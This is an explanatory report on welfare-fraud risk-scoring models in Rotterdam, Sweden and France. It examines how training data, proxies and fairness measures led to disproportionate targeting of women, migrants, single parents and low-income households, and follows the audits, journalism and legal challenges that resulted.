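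People whom the city had investigated several times posed a further problem. In an early version of the data, the developers used the first investigation that had found something, if any had. Suppose every investigation has a 25% chance of finding something. Someone investigated once then has a 25% chance of a positive label, but someone investigated three times has a 58% chance, even if they behave the same way.

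Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that the project's purpose was to discover changes in people's circumstances quickly, so that they would not be paid too much or too little for long. A broad label suits that purpose fairly well, because honest mistakes need correcting too. But the city called the project "benefit fraud analytics", and the people it selected had to defend themselves in an interview. The city acknowledged that many violations occurred because recipients had to report small changes immediately, through a process that many of them did not understand. If people with poor Dutch make more of these mistakes, the model will learn to select people with poor Dutch for investigation.

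Even an accurate prediction of such mistakes would not settle what the city should do with it. In response to the 2021 audit described below, FNV en Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union and a civil rights platform, asked the city council to stop profiling recipients and help them with their paperwork. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) reported an independent committee's advice on the Rotterdam case in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*. The committee would allow more kinds of profiling if re-examination were a service that helped people correct their claims. It assumed that the city's actual checks were stricter than that, and for those it accepted age and missed appointments as criteria but rejected gender, postcode, low literacy and number of children.

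### How the training cases were selected

The version that Lighthouse Reports analysed had learned from 12,707 past investigations, about half of them positive. That share is too high to represent recipients in general. The developers wrote that almost all investigations began with a signal, such as a tip from the public, and that earlier random samples had found problems in only 10% to 25% of cases. The training data also included some random checks, but the city would not tell the journalists how it had selected each person.

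The data contained only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative set of that size would have contained about 880. Yet age was by far the most important feature in the city's own evaluation, and the model gave younger people higher scores despite having few examples of them.

Gemeente Rotterdam had seen another distortion in a 2017 pilot. Everyone in the high-risk group already had an entry in the city's fraud records, compared with 31% of a random group. The nine most important features in that version mainly recorded contact with the city, such as appointments, documents and earlier investigations. The developers asked whether people with many contacts broke the rules more often or were just more likely to be caught. They warned that the model could reinforce itself by repeatedly selecting the same people, an example of the selective labels problem.

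The pilot also suggested that the model was picking out people who were about to leave social assistance for good reasons. Among the high scorers, 8% had left for work or study, compared with 3% of the random group. The developers suspected that frequent contact with the city preceded both good and bad outcomes, and that the model had learned only about the bad ones.

The team did correct some errors in the data. An early model linked living outside Rotterdam to breaking the rules, but investigators had probably recorded those addresses only after discovering them. The team then wrote a script to reconstruct each file as it stood just before the investigation. Everyone could agree on that repair, but it did not correct for how people had been selected for investigation.

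### Performance against random selection

For the pilot, the developers drew 151 people from the thousand highest-scoring recipients and 101 at random from all recipients. Investigators did not know which group a person belonged to. The design was sound, but the groups were small.

| Result of the investigation | High scores | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit ended or money reclaimed | 40.4% | 30.7% |
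| Benefit ended | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| Money reclaimed | 23.8% | 24.8% |

The city concluded that the model worked. The difference in ended benefits was too large to attribute easily to chance, but there was no sign that the model found more cases in which the city reclaimed money. On the measure the team had chosen in advance, which combined both results, the gap was 9.7 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so the pilot did not settle whether the model worked.

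A later internal evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that found a problem, and random checks found one in 21% of cases, about 32% of the model's selections were correct. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". She was judging a curve that compares, at every possible threshold, the share of problem cases caught with the share of blameless people flagged. The model did poorly by that standard, but Rotterdam used only the top of the ranking. The improvement over random checks would mean about 105 more problems found per 1,000 investigations, which is of some use to an agency, although around 685 people would still be investigated for nothing.

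### The Court of Audit's findings

The city's Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam) examined Rotterdam's use of algorithms in 2021. Its report, *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"), used the welfare model as an example of poorly organised responsibility. The auditors could not trace what choices officials had made on ethical questions, and a recipient had no way to see how the algorithm had contributed to an invitation. They also warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results, and that the city had done too little to prevent this.

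The auditors found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms did better than older methods. The 2017 pilot was a partial exception, since the developers had compared its results with those of earlier themed investigations. Some of those investigations did nearly as well as the model. For example, a small trial on women living in someone else's household had found problems in 32% of cases. The city accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations.

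### Changing one trait at a time

Two years later, Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published tests of the model itself. Rotterdam had given them the code and, after months of negotiation, the trained model. The city had refused to release the training data but accidentally included it, without names or postcodes, in the source code of some charts.

The journalists first scored the people in the training data as they were and compared groups. Then they made copies of the data that differed in only one trait. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. Any change in a person's score between copies therefore came from that trait. The journalists counted a score as high if it fell within the top 10% of the training data.

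- **Language:** People were 2.22 times as likely to be above the threshold when all the language features indicated poor Dutch as when they indicated good Dutch.
- **Sex:** The model flagged people 1.25 times as often when they were women as when they were men.
- **Parenthood:** Parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times the expected rate. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the rate was only 1.09 times the expected one.

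Parenthood had little effect on its own, so most of the disadvantage for parents came through other features, such as a past relationship. For sex, the other features lowered women's scores relative to men's. Women's average score was about 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only the recorded sex produced a gap of almost 0.02. In an artificial dataset that the journalists built as a check, men were slightly more likely to be flagged overall, although being a woman still raised a person's score. In the 2017 pilot, women made up only 44% of the high-risk group, against 58% of the random group. An official who compares only the shares flagged could therefore miss that the model raises a woman's score because of her sex.

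Traits had larger effects in combination. The profile of a migrant mother, for example, was more than five times as likely to be flagged as that of a single Dutch man.

Lighthouse Reports did not have the labels, so it could not calculate how often the model wrongly flagged each group or whether the groups' real error rates differed. The people Lighthouse scored came from past investigations and tended to score higher than recipients in general. Changing one trait could also create unlikely profiles, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The tests covered only the last version of the model, though 70% of its variables were also in the 2017–2018 version. The results show how the model responded to these traits, but not how many innocent people it selected because of them.

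### Why deleting a trait leaves its proxies

The 315 features did not include race, ethnicity or place of birth. Leaving these out probably didn't reduce accuracy much, since an early model that used only year of birth, sex and country of birth had predicted no better than chance. But other features carried information about origin. A hypothetical group of 1,000 recipients shows how this works and why deleting the most obvious proxy is not enough.

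| | Migrant background | No migrant background |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 500 | 500 |
| Have not passed the language requirement | 300 | 50 |
| Have had many appointments with the city | 280 | 130 |

Suppose past investigations found a problem with 30% of people who had not passed the language requirement and 15% of those who had, regardless of background. A model that uses this feature gives its highest risk scores to the 350 people who have not passed. If the city investigates 100 of them at random, about 86 will have a migrant background.

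The developers now delete the language feature and train the model again. People who have not passed the requirement have more appointments because the city calls them in to discuss it. In this example, 80% of them have had many appointments, against 20% of everyone else. As a result, 25% of people with many appointments have recorded problems, compared with 17% of people with few. The new model ranks the 410 people with many appointments highest, and about 68 of every 100 people selected will have a migrant background. The investigations will also find about 25 problems, down from 30. If the developers deleted appointments as well, the model would rely on whichever remaining feature is related to them.

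In Rotterdam's data, several features about meetings with the city also reflected whether a person had met the language requirement, and caseworkers often expected people who had not met it to take longer to find a job. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city could have identified the bias against migrant mothers beforehand by examining the model's categories. A list of features would have been a good reason to test for bias, but the list alone does not show the size or direction of an effect. Turkish speakers, for instance, were underrepresented in the high-risk group.

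### Why the city gave up on a better model

Rotterdam changed the selection of variables four times before it suspended the model in 2021. The model's code included a test for whether certain groups were overrepresented among high scores. The city said it had never run that test but had run similar ones, which did find overrepresented groups. In 2021 Richard Moti, the alderman responsible, maintained that there was "no bias in both the input and output".

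The city then tried to develop a replacement. Annemarie de Rotte, its director of income, said that a new model "must not have any appearance of bias" and must be easy to explain. The city also came to see the language features as an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it noted that some Dutch-born residents have low literacy too. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had said that selecting people by language is indirect discrimination by origin, in which a seemingly neutral criterion puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage.

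In September 2023, Gemeente Rotterdam (2023) told the city council that it had paused the work. According to the Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city did so because it could not rule out that the model used information related to nationality or origin. The same entry states that the old model did not process age, which is hard to reconcile with the city's own evaluation.

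More than half of Rotterdam's residents are first- or second-generation migrants, and welfare files contain many facts about language, housing and work. Hardly any useful feature could therefore meet a condition that excludes every link with origin. Amsterdam had required its model to produce an equal share of wrongly flagged people, which officials could at least measure. Rotterdam instead restricted the model's inputs, which left the city without a model. By 2023 it was choosing people for re-examination at random.

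The city accepted the journalists' overall findings on bias and replied that no model could be completely free of bias. De Rotte stressed that human consultants had always made the decision about a person's benefit. Accenture, which had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes" in 2017, replied that it had delivered a "startup model" and handed it over when its contract ended in 2018. The company declined to comment on the lack of transparency since then.

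The Court of Audit carried out a follow-up investigation in 2024. According to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, the Court's director, Marjolein van Asselt, told the city council that officials were still making ethical choices about algorithms, although those choices belonged to politicians.

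## Sweden's parental benefit model: an agency and its supervisor measure equal treatment differently

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, kept its model's code and variables secret, but Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained the results of 6,129 investigations from 2017. They could therefore compare the model's selections with the mistakes that investigators found in each group. In Rotterdam, journalists could not make this comparison because they had the model but no record of which flagged people had done anything wrong.

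### The benefit and its checks

Temporary parental allowance mainly covers the care of a sick child, normally one under 12, for up to 120 days per child each year. Försäkringskassan paid for 7.4 million days in 2017, at an average of SEK 930 (about €80) a day, according to its study of wrong payments, *Felaktiga utbetalningar från tillfällig föräldrapenning* (2019).

Parents declare on their honour that the child was ill and that they did not work. Before paying, the agency checks some applications at random and others because they match a high-risk profile. Staff ask the employer whether the parent was absent from work, and ask the preschool or school whether the child was absent.

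The agency has used machine learning to score applicants since at least 2013, according to Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024). It sent the applicants with the highest scores straight to its control department, which handles suspected fraud, instead of to an ordinary caseworker. The department's investigators can search social media, obtain data from schools and banks, and interview neighbours.

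### What the random checks add

The agency had chosen 1,047 of the 6,129 cases at random, and the model had selected the other 5,082. Unlike Rotterdam's training cases, most of which began with a signal, the random group shows how often applicants in general made mistakes, so it can be used to estimate the false positive rate.

To calculate the false positive rate for men, Lighthouse Reports started with the 977,730 people who applied in 2017. Men made up 43.94% of the random group, which implies 429,614 male applicants. Multiplying that number by the share of random checks on men that found nothing wrong gives the number of men with correct applications. The false positive rate is the number of men the model wrongly selected divided by the number with correct applications. The same steps work for every other group.

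The finding that women did not make more mistakes than men comes from a sample of about 460 men and 587 women. Roughly a quarter of applications had mistakes, so the comparison has a margin of error of about five percentage points, and women could make somewhat more mistakes than the sample suggests. But even a five-point difference, such as 30% against 25%, would make women only 1.2 times as likely as men to make a mistake in an application.

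An older experiment supports the same conclusion. *Excess use of Temporary Parental Benefit* (2007) used a randomised trial from spring 2006 to estimate that men were not entitled to 28% of the benefit they claimed, and women were not entitled to 19%.

Checks on a random sample can still miss mistakes. Staff cannot verify whether self-employed parents were absent from work, and private preschools do not have to disclose attendance. If men are more often self-employed, the sample may miss more of their mistakes. The control department's wider powers may also uncover mistakes that an ordinary check would miss, so part of the model's apparent advantage over random selection may come from more thorough investigation.

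### The supervisor's measure

In a 2018 report, the Inspectorate for Social Insurance (ISF), an independent state body that supervises the agency, concluded that the model, as then designed, did not provide equal treatment. For each group, ISF compared the group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the mistakes that the model found.

Women made up 56% of the random group, so if they make mistakes as often as men, they account for about 56% of all mistakes. The selection rates that Lighthouse Reports later calculated imply that about 64% of the mistakes the model found were women's. A woman's mistake was therefore about 1.4 times as likely to be found as a man's. ISF's measure in effect tests whether the model misses the same share of mistakes in each group, which is to say whether false negative rates are equal.

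The agency rejected the finding and questioned whether ISF's tests were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment". This objection is partly fair, because no single way is accepted. ISF's measure also leaves out parents who made no mistake, although they have the strongest reason to object to being investigated.

### Results for four pairs of groups

Lighthouse Reports obtained ISF's data through a freedom-of-information request after the agency refused to release the same dataset. The table gives the main results as ratios. A person has a "foreign background" if they, or both of their parents, were born abroad.

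| | Likelihood of selection | False positive rate | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | over 1.5 times | over 1.7 times | 1.08 times higher for men |
| Foreign compared with Swedish background | almost 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times higher for foreign background |
| No degree compared with degree | over 3.3 times | over 3 times | 1.19 times higher for no degree |
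| Income below compared with above the median | almost 3 times | over 3 times | 1.09 times higher for below the median |

The model disadvantaged women on all three measures. The incompatibility theorems don't justify this, because they apply when base rates differ, and the random checks found no evidence that women made more mistakes. A model could have treated men and women about equally on all three measures.

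The measures give conflicting results for people of foreign background. The next example uses the published ratios but assumes that half of the flags against people of Swedish background were correct and that 25% of that group's applications contained a mistake. The other numbers are calculated from these.

| Per 100,000 applicants | Swedish background | Foreign background |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 1,000 |
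| Flagged, mistake found | 200 | 600 |
| Flagged, nothing wrong | 200 | 400 |
| All applicants with nothing wrong | 75,000 | 62,500 |
| False positive rate | 0.27% | 0.64% |
| False discovery rate | 50% | 40% |

The model seems harsher on people of Swedish background when judged by the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken. But the false positive rate shows that an honest applicant of foreign background was 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as an honest applicant of Swedish background.

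In this example, mistakes are 1.5 times as common among people of foreign background as among people of Swedish background, but the model flags people of foreign background 2.5 times as often. The 1.5 figure assumes that half of the flags against people of Swedish background were correct. It would be 1.3 if 40% were correct and 1.8 if 60% were.

The agency could still defend that result. If the model selected only those 5,082 cases, as Lighthouse Reports assumed, it selected about one applicant in 190. When an agency takes only the highest scores, a moderate difference in error rates can produce a much larger difference among those selected. An official who wants to find as many mistakes as possible will accept that larger difference. ISF's measure requires detection in proportion to each group's mistakes, so the two sides would disagree even if they accepted every figure.

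The same defence is weaker for women because the extra flags against them were less reliable. But the data can't show why the model favoured men. The agency has not disclosed what the model predicted. For example, a model trained to find long false claims could select different people from one trained to find any mistake. Each version of the dataset also covered only one trait, so nobody could test how the model treated women of foreign background.

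### The agency's two-step test

After ISF's report, the agency designed its own procedure for checking equal treatment. Lighthouse Reports obtained a description of the procedure and applied it to the 2017 data.

1. For each group, the agency compares its share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The group fails if its share has at least doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the agency makes no adjustment and does not carry out the second step.
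2. For a group that fails, the agency compares its share of the people selected with its share of the mistakes the model found. A difference of more than 10 percentage points is a second failure.

If a group fails both steps, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency may use the model anyway.

Women pass the first step easily. If they are 1.5 times as likely as men to be selected, their share rises from 56% to about 66%, and men's falls from 44% to 34%. Neither group would fail until men's share fell to 22%, when a woman would be about 2.8 times as likely as a man to be selected.

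People with incomes below the median also pass, although they are almost three times as likely to be selected as people with incomes above it. If half of the applicants had incomes above the median, that group would make up 25.2% of those selected, and it would fail only if its share fell to 25%.

The result also depends on the size of the group, even when each applicant in it is at the same disadvantage. If people of foreign background are 2.5 times as likely to be selected as other applicants and make up 25% of applicants, they make up 45% of those selected. That is less than double, so the model passes. If they make up 15% of applicants, they make up 31% of those selected, which is more than double, so the model fails.

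Only people with a degree failed the first step, because their share had halved. They passed the second step, as did every other group when the journalists applied it to all of them. The second step is a loose version of predictive parity. If two groups each make up half of the people selected, the difference exceeds 10 points only when one group's flags are correct more than 1.5 times as often as the other's. The largest ratio in the Swedish data was 1.2. A group that makes up 10% of those selected cannot fail by having too few correct flags, because even if every flag against it were wrong, the difference would be exactly 10 points, which is within the limit.

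The model that ISF had found unequal therefore passes the procedure, although no one disputes the data. Neither step uses the number of honest people in each group, which could be estimated from the random sample. The agency told the journalists that it uses the procedure, but refused to disclose how often or with what results.

### Is an investigation a disadvantage?

Anders Viseth, who oversees the agency's fraud algorithm, argued that an investigation disadvantages nobody because a human makes the final decision. Lighthouse Reports (2024) replied that the agency delays payments during investigations, and described parents left without money for basic needs.

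Human review can prevent a wrong refusal, and the agency maintains that everyone entitled to the benefit receives it. But a parent who eventually gets the money may already have missed a rent payment, and investigators may already have interviewed the neighbours. The agency declined to explain why it tested for equal treatment if it did not consider investigation a disadvantage, saying only that it had found the test "appropriate".

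The defence also assumes that the reviewers decide correctly. In the agency's 2019 study, staff ran ordinary checks on 1,013 randomly selected applications, without prior suspicion, and initially found mistakes in 269. The agency dropped 12 of those findings before it classified the causes, because employers or preschools had supplied further evidence.

ISF later reviewed how the control department handled cases across several benefits in 2024. Försäkringskassan's reply, *Svar på ISF-rapport* (2026), summarises the criticism. ISF found shortcomings in documentation and in the reasons given for decisions, and too little regard for privacy, for example during unannounced home visits. In some cases it questioned whether investigators had a legal basis for their actions and whether they had been impartial. The agency answered that in 2025 it had trained investigators in interviewing and taken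 measures on unannounced home visits. The review weakens the claim that the investigation reliably corrects a bad selection, although it did not compare cases selected by the model with other cases.

Human decisions can also produce group differences. *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office (Riksrevisionen), lists ISF's *Sjuk och (o)likabehandlad* (2024), on sickness benefit, among studies that found systematic differences between groups in how agencies handled cases. The audit report also cites information from the Social Insurance Agency that caseworkers tended to assume that people with foreign-sounding names did not speak Swedish. They sent these people letters instead of phoning, which risked longer waits.

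### How two wrong days became fraud

The agency has estimated that it wrongly pays out SEK 1.3 billion (€113 million) a year in temporary parental allowance, of which SEK 800 million goes to parents who cheat. Officials used figures like these to justify the model and the secrecy around it, and the figures helped the agency obtain new powers.

The second figure depends on the rule that two or more wrongly paid days count as fraud. Two days were worth about SEK 1,860 (€160) at the average payment in 2017. Under this rule, a parent who misunderstands the form for two days has committed fraud, but not one who knowingly claims a single false day.

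The agency's 2019 study had used a different rule. Staff reviewed each faulty application and treated an error as honest if, for instance, the parent had probably misunderstood the form or had made no errors in later applications. One parent who claimed two full days entered the total of 16 hours' absence for each day instead of eight, which staff counted as an honest error. But if a parent did not respond after the agency pointed out a mistake, staff classed the mistake as suspected intent.

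| Rule for suspected or assumed intent | Share of faulty applications |
|---|---|
| Staff assessment, with no response counted as suspected intent (2019 study) | 60% |
| Two or more wrongly paid days | nearly 25% |
| Four or more wrongly paid days | just over 6% |

The first row is only roughly comparable with the other two because the samples and the definitions of a faulty application differ. Still, changing the cut-off from two days to four reduces the apparent share of fraud by about three quarters, without any new evidence about the parents' intentions. The agency refused to explain why it had chosen two days, saying that an explanation would help people commit fraud.

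The 2019 rule has its own weakness. A parent may fail to respond to a letter because they read its language poorly.

Court outcomes give little support to the higher estimates. In 2022 the control department investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud involving this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, of which 24% ended in a conviction (166) or a plea bargain (83). The remaining 76% were not necessarily honest mistakes, because a case can fail when intent is hard to prove. But investigators had already considered all of these cases suspicious enough to report.

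The choice of rule also affects how the agency should respond. The 2019 study attributed many of the honest errors to complicated rules and unclear information from the agency. Clearer forms would help prevent those errors, but if fraud makes up most of the estimate, there is a stronger case for more investigators and a model to direct them.

### Withdrawal without a ruling

According to Amnesty International, the agency's own data protection officer warned in 2020 that the agency had no legal basis for profiling people in this way.

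Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened a case on 19 June 2025, prompted in part by the Lighthouse Reports investigation. IMY asked in its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), which personal data the agency processed, how any algorithm worked and whether the agency had assessed the risks to privacy. IMY planned to ask more specific questions about compliance with data protection law later.

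IMY never reached that stage. On 5 September the agency answered that it had used a machine-learning risk profile but had withdrawn it just over a month earlier and had no current plans to use it again. IMY closed the case on 18 November because the processing it had intended to examine had stopped, leaving no grounds for further investigation (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The decision does not rule on whether the model was lawful.

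The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the model so that it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI regulation (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*). It did not plan to resume using it, because employers now report employees' absences and the agency expected these data to be fairly accurate. Absence reports can show directly whether a parent was at work on a day they claimed, though not whether the child was ill, so the agency has less need to judge people by how much they resemble past offenders.

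People whom the model selected have little chance of obtaining a ruling themselves, because Sweden's Equality Ombudsman mainly acts on individual complaints and applicants did not know that an algorithm had flagged them. Riksrevisionen also found that the seven agencies it audited seldom looked for ethnic discrimination unless someone had complained. One of them, the Social Insurance Agency, had sometimes compared refusal rates for people born in Sweden and abroad, but only the police had used such a comparison to look for discrimination. The Swedish government agreed that discrimination could go undetected and instructed the Ombudsman to help agencies examine the risk.

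The Social Insurance Agency wrote in February 2026 that a new benefit-crime department, better legal tools and new technology would help it develop more accurate checks on its own initiative. Its reply to ISF does not mention a new scoring model.

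## France's family benefit score: targeting overpayments and low incomes

Every month the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), France's national family benefits fund, calculates a risk score for each of the 13.8 million households that receive its benefits. Local funds pay out family allowances, housing aid, the minimum-income benefit RSA, the in-work benefit *prime d'activité* and other benefits, and also carry out the checks. CNAF began using a new model in January 2026 and, unlike the Swedish agency, published its code. It had trained the model on randomly chosen files, so the selective labels problem that distorted Rotterdam's data hardly affects it. The French dispute is therefore mostly about the objective, and it has reached the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

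### The models of 2018 and 2026

CNAF built its previous model in 2018, trained it on files covering October 2015 to March 2017, and used it from late 2019. The government has since changed the in-work benefit, housing aid and the way people declare their income. *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (CNAF, 2026) describes the replacement, which was trained on 12,000 randomly checked files covering October 2021 to March 2023. CNAF will leave this model unchanged for several years, so the results of checks on the files it selects cannot affect it.

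Both models target overpayments that total at least €600 and last at least six months. In the random sample, 18% of files had such an overpayment. CNAF kept the €600 threshold although benefits have risen with inflation, so the target now includes errors that are smaller in real terms.

The model is a logistic regression, which combines the effects of all the features into a probability between 0 and 1. CNAF publishes each effect as an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, and an odds ratio is the number by which a feature multiplies them, other things being equal. Consider a household with a 10% risk of a large overpayment:

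- Its odds are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.11.
- If it averages more than €250 a month in in-work benefit, the odds ratio is 2.7, and the odds become 0.30.
- Odds of 0.30 correspond to a risk of 0.30 / 1.30 = 23%.

The risk has grown 2.3 times, not 2.7 times, although CNAF sometimes describes its odds ratios as multipliers of risk.

The 2026 model has two sub-models. Since March 2025, the quarterly income declarations for RSA and the in-work benefit have come prefilled with figures from employers and other agencies, which should prevent many mistakes. A check covers the previous two years, so it can include months before and after this change. One sub-model, with 17 features, scores the earlier months, and another, with 11, scores the later ones. CNAF weights the two scores by the number of months each covers. At the start of July 2026, for example, 16 of the previous 24 months had prefilled declarations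 in most of the country. A household with scores of 0.6 and 0.3 would get 8/24 × 0.6 + 16/24 × 0.3 = 0.4. The first sub-model drops out of the calculation in March 2027.

| Feature | Odds ratio before prefilling | Odds ratio after prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| All benefits above €1,400 a month, compared with under €200 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| RSA above €560 a month | 1.8 | not used |
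| Two or more changes in RSA entitlement in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| A child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| A partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Repeated downward corrections of prefilled income | not used | 2.9 |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A guardian manages the file | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The corrections feature applies when a household lowers its prefilled income by more than €150 a month on average in at least two declarations and the specialist unit has not checked the change. CNAF told its ethics committee that such corrections are rare and usually mistaken, but it acknowledged that the prefilled figures are sometimes wrong, mostly because information arrives late. In the sample, 48% of households with this pattern met the target. A household that rightly corrects the state's figures therefore gets a much higher score.

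CNAF kept a sensitive feature only if the benefit rules could explain its link with overpayments. It kept the age of children because some payments stop at a certain age, and removed gender and address because the rules could not explain a link. It also removed nationality, although the rules for foreign claimants could have explained one. It left out data on earlier checks and most behavioural data, such as how often people log in or phone. Earlier French versions and Rotterdam's model had used these kinds of data.

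### From a ranked list to a check

Inspectors receive a list of files in descending order of score. They can skip a high-scoring file because they also use other information and, for on-site checks, plan efficient routes. Local funds carried out 166,000 checks from these lists in 2024, down from about 254,000 in 2021. CNAF points out that this was less than 1% of its checks that year, but 92% of the total were automatic corrections from data exchanges. Of the on-site checks, which give inspectors the widest powers, 46% came from the score. Only 7% of the score-based checks led CNAF to classify a case as fraud.

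How closely inspectors follow the ranking matters for the court case. Under the 2018 model, they checked within a year 28% of households with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, 54% between 0.7 and 0.8, 60% between 0.8 and 0.9 and 63% above 0.9. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025) cites the 37% left unchecked in the top band as a sign that selection is not automatic. The same minutes record that inspectors checked almost every file in the top 1% of scores. Both can be true if well over 1% of households score above 0.9. Some files may also have gone unchecked because inspectors must wait at least 12 or 18 months before checking the same household again.

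### Overpayments but not underpayments

A quarter of the €1.68 billion that CNAF corrected through all its checks in 2024 was money it owed to claimants. But the model does not look for households that receive too little, and members of CNAF's ethics committee, which includes outside experts and charities, objected that mistakes go in both directions. CNAF's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025) reports the fund's reply that claimants or local funds correct 90% of underpayments within two years, but only 40% of overpayments. CNAF derived these figures from its random checks.

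This is a good reason if the objective is to remove as many lasting errors as possible. If there were 100 errors of each kind, 60 overpayments and 10 underpayments would remain after two years. These figures are less informative about harm, because a family that waits 18 months for money it needed at once counts as a corrected case. Neither the family nor the fund has corrected the remaining 10% of underpayments, so a check may be the best chance of finding them. CNAF's random checks look for both overpayments and underpayments, so it could have defined the target as a large, lasting error in either direction.

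The fund does use its data in separate campaigns to reach people who may be missing benefits they are entitled to, notably the in-work benefit. Committee members called such work the essential counterpart to detecting overpayments. The campaigns resemble the alternative that Hans de Zwart proposed in Amsterdam, but they run alongside the checks, and a household's chance of being checked still depends only on what it may owe.

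The €600 minimum also affects which households can score high. A household that gets €50 a month reaches €600 only if it receives its entire benefit in error for a year, while one that gets €1,400 reaches it in six months if its payments are about 7% too high. CNAF accepts that this "mécaniquement" (mechanically) raises the risk for households with larger benefits. When the ethics working group discussed a higher minimum, such as €1,000, it noted that CNAF could not measure the effect on different groups without building another complete model, which it considered disproportionate work. CNAF had compared some alternatives using descriptive statistics and found none more suitable, so it kept the old target without knowing how another would have distributed the checks.

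### Which households score highest

In October 2025, CNAF's statistics department compared households in the top 5% of scores with all claimants. The organisations challenging the score submitted this internal study to the court. *Mémoire en réplique* (December 2025), by their lawyer, Alexis Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, gives the study's figures for the 2018 model.

| Households | Share of all claimants | Share of top 5% of scores | Share of score-based checks in 2024 |
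|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving RSA | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receiving in-work benefit | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| Receiving three or more benefits | 19% | 49% | 54% |
| Single parents | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Single mothers | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| Main claimant unemployed | 10% | 20% | 22% |
| Receiving the allowance for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| One adult, foreign nationality | 8% | 21% | 23% |
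| Two adults, both French | 29% | 16% | 17% |

The study also shows that high scores were concentrated among lower-income households, with one income band making up 30% of households but 67% of the top scores. The December filing puts this band at one to two times the minimum wage, whereas the next filing says the households over-represented under the new model have incomes of no more than the minimum wage.

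Committee members saw no great difference between the new model and the old one for most benefits and groups. CNAF agreed, explaining that the benefit system had kept broadly the same structure. Single parents make up 43% of the highest-scoring 5% under both the 2018 model and the first new sub-model, and 40% under the second. According to the applicants, couples with at least one foreign partner are also over-represented in the new model, although it contains no information on nationality.

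Single parents' scores rise because they more often receive the benefits that the model associates with errors. The feature for adults' work status does not raise the score for 98% of them, because it puts them in a neutral category with an odds ratio of 1. CNAF told the committee that its variables reflect the rules of each benefit, not social categories. That correctly describes how the model works, but such variables can still act as proxies for social categories.

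Single parents' higher scores partly reflect a higher rate of errors. In the random sample, 31% of single-parent files had a large, lasting overpayment, which implies a rate of about 15.5% for other households. Single parents are therefore twice as likely to have such an overpayment, but under the 2018 model they are four times as likely to be in the top 5% of scores and five times as likely to be in the top 1%. As in Sweden, selecting only the highest scores enlarges a real difference between groups.

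CNAF expects to check more households in future and so go further down the list. It estimates that single parents make up about half of the top 1% (138,000 households) and 40–43% of the top 5% (690,000). Checking the top 5% instead of the top 1% would lower their share but raise the number of single-parent households checked from about 69,000 to more than 275,000.

The study tests only for statistical parity. CNAF could also estimate each group's false positive rate by scoring the files it checks at random. Committee members pointed out that CNAF has to choose between fairness criteria. They also wanted to know which households score so low that they escape checks altogether.

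### Low incomes "by construction"

*Mémoire en observations* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, January 2026) quotes a brief of 20 January 2026 in which CNAF told the court that the score's targeting tends "par construction" (by construction) to affect low-income households more than better-off ones. CNAF added that the model targets households with no income less heavily, and that selecting households at random or by the size of their benefit payments would put different pressure on certain groups. The applicants replied that this construction is what makes the system discriminatory, and they read the passage as an admission that CNAF aims at people with low incomes. However, the passage describes an effect of looking for overpayments in means-tested benefits, not an aim of targeting poor people.

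The odds ratios support CNAF's account of how the effect arises. Income has little influence on the score until it reaches twice the minimum wage, where the odds fall by half or more. The type and amount of benefits have larger effects. People with no income often have simpler declarations than people whose small wages change from month to month.

Its claim about random selection is accurate but incomplete. Under random selection, the 28% of sampled households with no income would face more checks, and so would the 20% with at least twice the minimum wage, of whom only 4% met the target. Households on RSA would make up about 13% of checks instead of 51%, and single parents 16% instead of 49%. Checks would shift largely towards people who now face few of them. CNAF would find a large overpayment in only about 18% of checks, a lower rate than it achieves now.

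### The challenge before the Conseil d'État

Fifteen organisations filed case no. 498440 on 15 October 2024 to challenge CNAF's implicit refusal to withdraw the scoring system. CNAF's director had not answered their request, and under French law this silence became a rejection on 16 September 2024. The social workers' association ANAS has published their application. Ten more organisations have since joined the case, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), the digital rights group named first in the application.

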